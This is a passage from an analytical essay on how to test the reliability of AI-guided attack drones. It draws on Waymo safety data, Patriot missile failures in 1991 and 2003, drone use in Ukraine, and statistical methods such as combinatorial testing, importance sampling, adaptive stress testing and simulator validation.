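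The update may have made a difference even though most of the violations came after it, because Waymo's mileage was growing quickly and schools had started looking for violations. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update. A stopped school bus is a rare condition, but every American driver learns about it. Waymo's engineers presumably knew about it too, and the cars still passed stopped buses.

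In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). That March, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the data Waymo must give the government, because companies report collisions.

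The comparison with human drivers also leaves out some collisions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison, and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is fair because police data also don't count human drivers whose cars weren't touched, but it omits some of the harm a badly placed car can cause.

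The overall figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience. This does not seem to justify dismissing the injury results, which have stayed good through years of updates. The objection is stronger for behaviour around school buses, because one software change could undo good behaviour there without affecting the crash rate.

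### What a brigade would have to do without

Driving the cars on city streets has settled the question of injuries there because the conditions were favourable. The cars record every mile and survive most of their mistakes. The law requires the company to report crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash. Streets change slowly, and hardly anyone on them tries to make the cars fail.

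A brigade at war has few of these advantages. The attack drone destroys itself along with any recordings it has not transmitted, and the wreck lies behind enemy lines, where nobody has to report a mistake to the brigade. The front moves, and the enemy deliberately changes its vehicles and decoys.

Waymo collected its 271 million driverless miles only after it put driverless cars on the streets, so it had to base the decision to deploy them on other evidence. An army that plans to learn its drone's failure rate from the first 30,000 engagements has to accept the consequences of any failures during them.

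### A clock error at Dhahran

Patriot, an American air defence system, shows how a weapon can fail in conditions its testers did not expect. Engineers originally designed it to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, where crews would move often to avoid detection and run the system for only a few hours at each site. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used it to defend fixed sites against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

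On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with each count.

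| Hours of continuous running | Error in the clock | Shift in where the radar looked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of operation, the radar was searching too far from the missile's actual position to track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

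Earlier use had not included long continuous running, and more short tests would not have helped. A thousand four-hour tests would have provided 4,000 hours of experience, but the shift would never have exceeded 30 metres. The failure-free bound would have looked better and better, while failure at hour 100 remained practically certain.

The army had a warning on February 11, when it received data from recorders that Israeli crews had attached to their Patriots. The data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which by simple proportion would take 20 hours. GAO found that army officials never did this calculation, because they assumed that no one ran the system for that long. On February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds, and doing it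 every few hours would have solved the problem.

American commanders had recorders too but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

### Friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But American crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

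The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. It also failed to answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display.

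The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributory factors. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

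Patriots shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, on April 2. Two batteries and their command centre mistook it for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The operators took the second detection as independent confirmation, although both batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

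*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the missiles came to be launched. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the army's study of human performance in the two incidents. After the Tornado incident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. This safeguard created a new way to fire by mistake. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

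Testing had revealed some of these problems. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The army assumed that operators would catch these mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could. Nor had the tests established how a crew trained to trust the software would perform when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

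Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements American crews made. When real targets are this scarce, even a tiny error rate per friendly aircraft produces a large share of wrong engagements.

Suppose the army had wanted that share to be 1%, with the same nine real missiles. The chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft would have to be about 1 in 450,000 per sortie. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence, with each sortie as one trial, would take about 1.35 million sorties without such a shootdown, or 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole war.

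After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the crews from firing without its permission, and they launched no more missiles in that war. The Army rewrote the software and tested it with a retrained unit. Hawley reports that friendly-fire shootings like those of 2003 were still far too frequent in that test.

### What drones in Ukraine have demonstrated

Combat in Ukraine involves many more launches than Patriot ever made. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukrainian forces had used over 10,000 Hornet attack drones against targets inside Russia in about three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI for guidance and targeting. At that pace, they would pass 30,000 launches in nine months. If every launch led to an engagement and none was unintended, that would support a claim that at most 1 in 10,000 engagements would be unintended. The number of trials is therefore no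 longer the main obstacle, but a count of launches does not show what the drones hit.

There is decent evidence that the technology helps drones reach their targets. Software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight came into wide use on small drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art. Some drones also find their way without satellite navigation by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored images, Ukraine's defence ministry told Euromaidan Press (2026). Units would probably not keep using these systems so widely if they did not work.

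Breaking Defense (2025) described a think-tank report that found AI made drones three or four times as likely to hit their targets. This estimate of hit rates has little bearing on how often a drone attacks something its operators did not intend. If a pilot chose the target, the estimate also doesn't measure how well the software would choose one.

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95% of the process automated, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). That 95% is not a success rate. One success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the interceptor works at least 5% of the time. If there were earlier, unannounced attempts, it shows even less.

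Sales figures are weak evidence of a weapon's reliability. In 2024, one maker of targeting software had sold over 15,000 units and delivered more than 10,000. Its representative could say that three tanks had "definitely" been destroyed, along with many supply targets, The Christian Science Monitor reported. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because many units may never have flown and others may have destroyed tanks unobserved. Heavy jamming around valuable targets sometimes prevented the company from confirming strikes visually. Jamming is also the main reason to use such software, so strikes are hardest to confirm where the software is most needed.

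In an interview with Euromaidan Press, one pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting was less enthusiastic than ministers and manufacturers, calling it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. This is one person's experience, and the software may have improved since, but knowing a condition in which the drone fails can be more useful to a commander than knowing its average hit rate.

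CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal definition of "autonomous" and that its military used the word interchangeably with "unmanned". It reported that AI was assisting with particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets, but was not running whole missions. A record of 10,000 "autonomous" strikes could therefore consist mostly of strikes in which a person picked the target, and would then provide little evidence about a drone that has to find its own target after losing its link to the operator.

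### Whether combat is the best test

Supporters of fielding weapons early can argue that no test range reproduces a real enemy, and that an army learns more from a month of fighting than from a year of trials. There is a lot of truth in this. Israeli crews found Patriot's clock error within weeks in the field, although the system had been in service for seven years. Ukrainian developers retrain their models on pictures from the front, including disguises that no tester had thought of, and pilots may well know about a new decoy within a day of its first use.

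Combat is therefore very good at revealing failures, provided that somebody sees them. It is much worse at showing that failures are rare. Suppose a drone makes $n$ attacks, and whenever one is unintended, there is a chance $d$ that the brigade finds out and records it. If the brigade has recorded no unintended attacks, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about

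$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

With 10,000 attacks and perfect records, the bound is about 1 in 3,300. If the brigade would discover only one mistake in twenty, the bound rises to 1 in 167. If nobody knows the chance of discovery, no number of attacks can establish a bound.

That chance may be very low for the worst mistakes. An observer who sees only distant smoke may record a burnt-out family car as a destroyed truck, and so count a failure as a success. The people on the ground are more likely to know what was hit, but they are on the other side. After the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators examined the weapon and worked out what had happened, not the Russians who had launched it.

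A good combat record can also make an army overconfident. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the US Army complacent about the automatic mode. Crews described close calls with friendly aircraft in that war but shot none down, and the army later reduced its crews' training and experience. In 2003 the enemy's missiles were easier to hit, but many friendly aircraft were in the air. The 1991 record provided little evidence about the risk of shooting them down. An enemy who studies the weapon can change conditions much faster than they changed between those two wars.

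Feedback is fast only compared with weapons procurement. The Patriot software was corrected five days after the Israeli data arrived, but the update took another ten days to reach the battery at Dhahran. During those ten days, the people the battery was protecting did not know about the fault. A drone brigade can probably install an update within hours, but someone has to notice the mistake first.

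A brigade would get stronger evidence from filming 300 randomly chosen attacks than from 10,000 launches with no complaints. Before launch, it could pick 300 of its next 10,000 flights at random and send a second drone to film what each one hits. If all 300 attacks were on intended targets, the brigade could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks in that period were unintended. But it would have to count every flight it picked, including those on which jamming cut off the second drone's video. If it lost a third of the videos to jamming, it would know least about the flights on which the attack drone was most likely to be selecting its own target.

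## Scenario-based testing and simulation

Scenario-based testing can reveal a drone's mistakes before launch, whereas a brigade that films its attacks learns about them only afterward. Testers describe situations that worry them, such as a truck with a red cross crossing a bridge, and check how the drone behaves as they vary parameters such as the truck's speed. They can stage a few of these scenarios on a range and run the rest in simulation, where a computer generates what the drone's camera would see and nobody gets hurt if the drone attacks. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires test strategies to include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions".

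### From a road to a list of tests

Testers begin by defining the operating envelope. For the jammed drone, this might be the supply road and the fields within 500 metres of it, in daylight, without snow, and with at least two kilometres of visibility. They then list the factors that could affect the drone and divide each into levels.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Military truck, civilian truck, pickup, bus, tractor |
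| Marking | None, army number, company logo, red cross on the side, red cross on the roof |
| Height of the sun | 5°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Dust | None, light, moderate, heavy, thick enough to hide the vehicle for a second |
| Movement | Parked, steady, braking, turning, leaving the road |

Choosing levels involves some guesswork. Testers who try the sun at 5° and 15° assume that nothing odd happens at 9°, which is a risky assumption with an image recogniser.

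Next, the testers generate cases by drawing them at random in the proportions found on the road, copying them from reconnaissance video, asking pilots what worries them, or letting a program pick combinations. They can estimate a failure rate from random draws that follow the operational profile, but not directly from a collection of hard cases. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) warn in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* that favouring some scenarios over others can lead testers to the wrong conclusions.

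The testers also have to decide what counts as a pass before they run any tests. They might require that the drone never dives at a vehicle with a visible red cross, and that it breaks off if it loses sight of the target for more than a second. They also need to set a minimum attack rate against military trucks, such as nine in ten, so that a drone that never attacks doesn't pass.

Finally, testers measure coverage. If they count only single levels, five tests could cover the whole table, since each test uses one level of every factor. Those five tests might never combine heavy dust with a red cross, so testers usually require more than single-level coverage.

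### Covering every pair

If the full list has 20 factors with five levels each, there are $5^{20}$ combinations, or about 95 trillion, which is far too many to test even in a simulator.

Covering every pair of levels takes far fewer tests. There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 factors and 25 ways to combine their levels, which makes 4,750 pairs. One test sets all 20 factors at once, so it covers 190 pairs, and in the best case 25 tests would cover all 4,750. Some overlap is unavoidable, however. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) suggests allowing for up to two or three times the minimum, which here means up to 50 or 75 tests.

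| What the tests cover | Minimum number of tests | Allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 25 | 50–75 |
| Every combination of three | 125 | 250–375 |
| Every combination of four | 625 | 1,250–1,900 |
| Every combination of six | 15,625 | 31,000–47,000 |

An army could fly the first row of this table and simulate the last.

Whether that would be enough depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data management system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. One of those studies covered 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions at once. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more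 than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, covering all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing detected, though this does not guarantee finding all defects. In its 2024 manual, the Department of Defense lists combinatorial testing among the methods it wants testers to use for AI.

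The method did less well on the one piece of autonomous software in Kuhn and colleagues' comparison, a program that planned a NASA spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs found over 80% of certain flaws in the planner, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events or when the inputs are continuous. When a drone approaches a truck, its inputs are continuous and a failure can depend on the sequence of events.

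### Whether the rule holds for learned components

The interaction rule makes sense for software written as explicit rules. A programmer's mistake often takes effect only when a condition is met, such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2", and few programmers write conditions with ten parts. A learned component has no such conditions. It adds up small contributions from the whole picture, and many slight disturbances can therefore have the same effect as a large one.

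Suppose a drone's recogniser gives a marked ambulance a score of 0.90, and the drone holds fire while the score is above 0.50. Dust, glare, blur, mud, shadow and camera shake each lower the score by 0.07. Any five of them leave it at 0.55, but all six lower it to 0.48 and the drone attacks. Testers who tried every combination of up to five disturbances would find no failures. *TestifAI* (2026), which proposes another way to test learned components, notes that combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors.

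*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, November 2026) gives some idea of how much testers miss when they vary only one condition at a time. Wan and Wang studied four models that answer questions about photographs. They degraded the pictures in five ways, such as blur, and the wording of the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 40 tests with a single kind of damage and 400 that combined damage to the picture with damage to the wording. One model still answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question had a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" when both happened together.

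The two most accurate models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on questions where they had passed every test of a single factor. Yet one model failed at least one combination on 26% of these questions, and the other on 29%. Covering every pair of factor levels takes 25 tests per question, and on average these tests found only 53% to 57% of the questions vulnerable to some combination. Using the 25 tests on the strongest damage first found 65% to 68%, and starting with the combinations that other models had failed most often found about 80%.

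These were fairly small models answering questions about everyday photographs, so the percentages won't carry over to a weapon. The experiment also had only four factors (the type and strength of each kind of damage), so it could not show whether learned components fail in combinations of seven or eight. But it does show that testing all pairs of factors can miss many failures. The same blur and typing errors also made a model fail on some pictures and not on others, so the picture is effectively another factor, with as many levels as there are pictures. An army that tests heavy dust with one truck in front of one barn has nominally covered the pair "truck and heavy dust", but it has tried hardly any of the scenes that fit this description.

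Reusing failures found in one system to test another has worked, which is encouraging. An army that has tested one drone model thoroughly can probably use the results to find faults in the next model much faster, if it kept the records.

### Complete coverage of an incomplete list

Coverage measures how much of a list that somebody wrote has been tested. Suppose the army has covered all 4,750 pairs on its list when civilians start welding cages onto their pickups. If a tester adds "caged pickup" as a sixth kind of vehicle, the list gains 95 pairs and coverage falls from 100% to 98%, though the drone is no worse than before. If caged pickups already made up a fifth of the traffic by then, a fifth of encounters were untested while reported coverage was still 100%.

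Tests can miss a fault because they omit a single value of one factor. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's and the software could not convert the number. Engineers could have tested every combination of conditions that Ariane 4 met without finding this fault.

More elaborate statistics don't fill the gap. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a way to estimate how a learned component performs in each of a set of situations and combine the estimates into an overall guarantee. According to the paper, the guarantee is only as complete as the list of situations, and with dozens of factors, many situations would have almost no data. The guarantee would then mostly reflect what the assessor believed beforehand.

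Testers can look for gaps in the list by comparing it with conditions in the field. The Department of Defense's manual suggests measuring whether combinations of features from the operational environment also occur in the test data. Once a reconnaissance drone had filmed some of the missing cages, this comparison would reveal the gap, and a Good–Turing estimate from the same video would indicate how many other kinds of vehicle the list might lack. Neither method accounts for changes that begin after the filming ends.

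### Making dangerous cases frequent

Simulation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to test situations that are on the list. When runs are sampled at random in realistic proportions, most show trucks behaving normally in decent light. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions much more often than they would occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate.

Suppose the drone is most likely to attack an ambulance when three things coincide: a truck has a red cross, dust hides the cross, and the truck turns just before the drone commits to its dive. If the three are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. The testers set the simulator so that each occurs half the time.

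| Condition | How often it really occurs | How often it occurs in the simulator | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck has a red cross | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.002 |
| Dust hides the cross | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | 0.04 |
| The truck turns at the last moment | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 0.1 |

Each weight is the real frequency divided by the simulated one. A run with all three conditions has a weight of 0.002 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.000008. Out of 8,000 runs, about 1,000 will have all three. If the drone attacks in 400 of those, the estimated rate of such attacks is

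$$\frac{400 \times 0.000008}{8{,}000} = 0.0000004$$

or 4 in 10 million encounters. In general, if $P(x)$ is the real probability of a run $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, each failure counts as $P(x)/q(x)$ failures. The 8,000 runs pin this rate down to within about 10%. Without importance sampling, testers would need a billion runs to see 400 of these attacks.

The estimate of 4 in 10 million applies only to the danger that the testers had in mind, and reporting it as the overall failure rate would be a serious error. About 1,000 of the 8,000 runs had none of the three conditions, and even if the drone made no mistakes in those, the testers could only say that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of ordinary encounters. The weights also depend on how often the conditions occur in reality, which the simulator can't check. If dust hides the cross one time in five instead of one time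 in fifty, the true rate of these attacks is ten times the estimate. Reweighting also can't account for caged pickups if the simulator has none.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated a self-driving car travelling 400 metres along a highway. In ordinary simulated traffic it crashed about once in 6 million drives, so measuring its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives. The team then trained software to control the surrounding cars. These behaved normally most of the time, but at selected moments one did something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the test car. Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent. After the results were reweighted to correct for the added danger, the crash rate matched the one from ordinary traffic. Measuring it this way took an average of 91,000 drives, about 2,100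 times fewer than in ordinary traffic.

The team also put a real car on two test tracks and fed it simulated traffic. The tests took 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each, so the speed-up was about 100,000-fold.

For the part of driving that Feng and colleagues simulated, their method reduces Kalra and Paddock's billions of miles to roughly a few weeks of work. But it measures how the car performs in a model of traffic, which the team built from recordings of real drivers. If real drivers sometimes do things that the model leaves out, the faster method will reach the same wrong answer as slower testing in that model, with fewer drives. The team also varied only other road users and the shape of the road, two of the six groups of factors that researchers use to describe driving scenes. It did not vary road furniture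 and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, the weather, or digital information, though Feng and colleagues say that they could add factors like weather by collecting more data.

An early version of their training method also produced traffic that made the car look safer than it was. They could tell because they also had the result from ordinary simulated traffic. An army that used importance sampling because the longer ordinary simulation was impractical would have no such result for comparison.

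### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers who mainly want to find faults don't need to estimate a failure rate. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls the chance events in the simulator, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's turns. The algorithm is rewarded for bringing the system closer to failure, and rewarded more for causing a failure through fairly likely events. Over thousands of runs, it learns which sequences of events are most dangerous. The reward favors likely events because almost any system fails if enough goes wrong at once, and engineers have little use for a crash that requires five very unlikely events in a row.

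In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are about to collide. They simulated 100 encounters between two aircraft and let the algorithm choose how the pilots flew when they had no instructions to follow. In 18 of them, the algorithm found a way to bring the aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so the climb the system had ordered took one aircraft towards the other.

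This does not mean ACAS X fails 18% of the time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the algorithm then picked the unluckiest moves it could find. Most of the resulting failures were extremely improbable. To get a failure rate, testers would have to add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure, including those the search never reached. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether failure was impossible or the algorithm had missed it.

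The search was still useful, because it found cases in which the system gave three aircraft the same instruction and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but an outside team found it without looking at the code. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used the method to test software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and called for more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians.

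For the drone, the algorithm could control the dust, the sun and the movements of the trucks. If it found that the recogniser overlooks a red cross when a truck turns slightly in low sun, engineers would have a specific fault to fix and testers would know what to stage on the range. If it found nothing after a month, that would be mildly reassuring, though how much depends on how good the search is. Testers can check the search by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the algorithm finds.

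### What a simulated failure rate is worth

Suppose the army runs 3 million simulated encounters in realistic proportions and the drone makes no unintended attack. The simulated failure rate is then below 1 in a million, with 95% confidence. Now let $\delta$ be the chance that an encounter would end differently in reality than in the simulator. In the worst case, every such difference hides a real failure, so

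$$r_{\text{real}} \le r_{\text{sim}} + \delta$$

If $\delta$ could be as high as 1%, the real failure rate could be as high as 1.0001%. After 3 million clean runs, the army can claim only that the drone fails in at most about 1 encounter in 100. Another 3 million clean runs would lower the limit only to 1.00005%.

To claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters lead to an unintended attack, the army would have to show that $\delta$, the probability that the simulated and live outcomes of an encounter differ, is also below 1 in 10,000. It could fly live encounters, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the outcomes. If all 300 match, $\delta$ is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that $\delta$ is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 matching live flights, as many as the army would have needed without a simulator. Similarly, if none of the 300 flights included an unintended attack, they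 would have been enough to show without a simulator that the rate of such attacks is below 1%.

Simulators tend to be wrong in ways that people partly understand, so a simulated failure rate can sometimes put a limit on the real one. If the army had good reason to believe that the real rate is at most ten times the simulated one, a simulated rate of 1 in a million would mean a real rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Aerodynamics can provide such a reason for a missile's flight, but no comparable theory exists for an image recogniser.

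The US Navy has faced the same problem with ship defence. After two Iraqi Exocet missiles hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, the Navy became more concerned about whether its ships could defend themselves. Firing many cruise missiles at a ship to find out is expensive and dangerous, so the Navy built a testbed that links models of the surroundings, the incoming missiles, the radars and the ship's own weapons. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) then had to work out how four live test events could help validate the testbed. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) describes its approach.

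Analysts compared the live events with simulated runs on several intermediate measurements, including the distance at which the ship first detected the missile. They fitted a formula in which this distance could depend on the type of missile, whether the run was live or simulated, and the combination of the two. The testbed passed that check if they detected no difference between live and simulated runs. DOT&E notes that other techniques would be more appropriate with more live data, but that statistics can be informative even with little live data.

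Measuring detection distances was a sensible choice, because a distance gives far more information than a hit or a miss. Four hits in four attempts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the defence works at least 47% of the time. But four distances are still too few to check a simulator closely. If detection distances normally vary by about 2 kilometres from run to run, the average of four live events is uncertain by about 2 kilometres in either direction, so a simulator that was off by 1 kilometre would probably pass. Even a simulator that predicts detection accurately may be wrong about what happens when three missiles arrive together.

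The drone's testers could use similar fidelity measures. They could compare how far away the drone first recognises a truck in live and simulated approaches, or photograph 1,000 real scenes, recreate them and count how often the recogniser gives both versions the same label. These measures are better than asking people whether the simulated pictures look realistic, because they check whether the recogniser responds to simulated scenes as it does to real ones. But testers would have plenty of real scenes of ordinary trucks for comparison and few of ambulances in heavy dust, which are the kind of scene the simulator is built to test. Good agreement on ordinary trucks doesn't guarantee good agreement on ambulances in dust.

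Analysts can also combine simulated and live results in one estimate, giving the simulated ones less weight. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr et al., 2023) describes several ways to do this with data from different stages of testing. Suppose the drone has 30 live flights and 10,000 simulated ones, all without a failure. If each simulated flight counts as a hundredth of a live one, the total is equivalent to 130 live flights, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.3%. If each counts as a tenth, the total is equivalent to 1,030 live flights, and the bound falls to 0.3%. The paper also discusses methods that estimate the weight from the data, but 30 live flights without a failure provide very little evidence of how well the simulator predicts failures.

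Statistical methods for scenario testing are still unsettled. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer methods to determine when to stop testing, how much risk remains, and what testers may claim about a simulator's fidelity.

### Simulators that learn, and enemies that choose

Engineers build a conventional simulator by hand, from models of light, terrain and vehicles. A newer kind, called a learned world model, is a neural network trained on large amounts of video until it can generate what a camera would see next. It can produce convincing dust and mud that would take an artist weeks to create, and a tester may be able to get a caged pickup by describing it in words. Turning a tester's idea into a thousand images therefore takes much less work.

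A world model adds a second learned component, alongside the drone's recogniser, whose errors nobody can fully predict. If its training video contains few ambulances in heavy dust, its version of that scene is partly extrapolated, and it will be least reliable in the rare conditions that testers most want to see. Small errors can also build up as the network generates each frame from the last, so that a red cross fades or a truck changes shape during the drone's approach. If the developers trained the recogniser and the simulator on similar footage, both may have the same gaps. The network can also generate events at frequencies unrelated to those on the real road. A world model is therefore better for inventing tests than for measuring a failure rate, unless somebody compares its output with live data in the conditions that matter.

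An enemy's behavior is harder to simulate than dust. Lee and colleagues could assign a realistic probability to each pilot's move because their statistical model was built from a large body of American radar data. No comparable data exist on how an enemy will respond to a drone it hasn't seen yet. Data on its response to the previous drone may be misleading, because the enemy adapts to each weapon.

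Testers can instead plan for the worst case among the scenarios they simulate. Suppose they simulate 20 disguises for civilian-looking decoys, of which 19 cause an unintended attack 1% of the time and one does so 40% of the time. A real enemy would use the most effective disguise everywhere, so for these 20 disguises the figure to plan with is 40%, not the average of about 3% that would result if the enemy picked at random. A search algorithm that plays the enemy is a good way to find the most effective disguise.

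But the algorithm can only use moves that someone programmed. In the Marines' test, a search through every combination of walking, running and crawling would not have included hiding under a cardboard box. Putting people in the simulator helps because they can ask for moves the simulator lacks. Soldiers who have fought against drones are likely to be better at this than the engineers who built the simulator.

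### Comparing versions and mapping the limits

Simulation is more reliable for comparing two versions of the software than for estimating how often either will fail. After retraining the drone, testers can run the old and new software through the same 10,000 simulated encounters. If the two behave differently in 60 of them, and the new version is worse in 50 of those, that is strong evidence that retraining made the software worse. This holds even if neither version's simulated failure rate is accurate, because an error in the simulator, such as dust that is a little too thin, is present in both sets of runs.

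Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing in this way to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X allowed a near collision and TCAS didn't, and found them in 10. All were very unlikely in practice, and ACAS X was much safer overall. But the search showed that ACAS X's later warnings, which avoid many unnecessary alarms, sometimes leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. An average over all encounters would not have revealed this weakness. The same kind of search could find situations that a drone handles worse after retraining.

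Test results kept separately for each class of situation also remain useful when the drone moves to another road. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) studies self-driving cars that move to a new city. It estimates the chance of failure in each class of situation as $1/(2+t)$ when the car has passed all $t$ tests in that class, then weights each class by how often it occurs.

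Suppose the drone has passed 1,000 tests that match the mix of vehicles on the supply road: 949 with enemy trucks, 50 with civilian vehicles and one with a red-cross truck. Counting any wrong decision as a failure, the formula gives an estimate of 23 failures per 10,000 encounters on that road. On the evacuation road, where 60% of the vehicles are civilian, the same results give 153 per 10,000. The estimate is higher because the army has little evidence about the vehicles the drone will now meet most often, not because the drone has become worse. If the army had divided the 1,000 tests to suit the evacuation road, using about 415 enemy trucks, 515 civilian vehicles and 70 red-cross trucks, the estimate for that road would be 22 per 10,000. An army can therefore prepare for a new road by adding tests where they are most needed, as long as the new road has the same kinds of vehicle in different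 proportions.

Simulation can also show where performance starts to decline. Testers might find that the drone recognises red crosses well until the sun drops to 12° above the horizon, and then gets rapidly worse. The angle may be wrong, because the simulator may not reproduce glare perfectly, but the army now knows which conditions to test in its few live flights. It could stage 100 approaches with the sun between 10° and 20°, find that the decline really begins at 15°, and forbid launches when the sun is below 20°.

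## Formal proof

A simulator, like a test range, shows what the drone does only in the cases that somebody runs. A formal proof can cover an unlimited number of cases at once, including some that nobody has thought of. To construct one, engineers need the program itself, a specification that states exactly what the program must do, and an environment model that states exactly what the world can do to it. If $x$ is something the world might do and $P(x)$ is the program's response, the proof establishes that

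$$P(x) \text{ satisfies } S \text{ for every } x \text{ in } E$$

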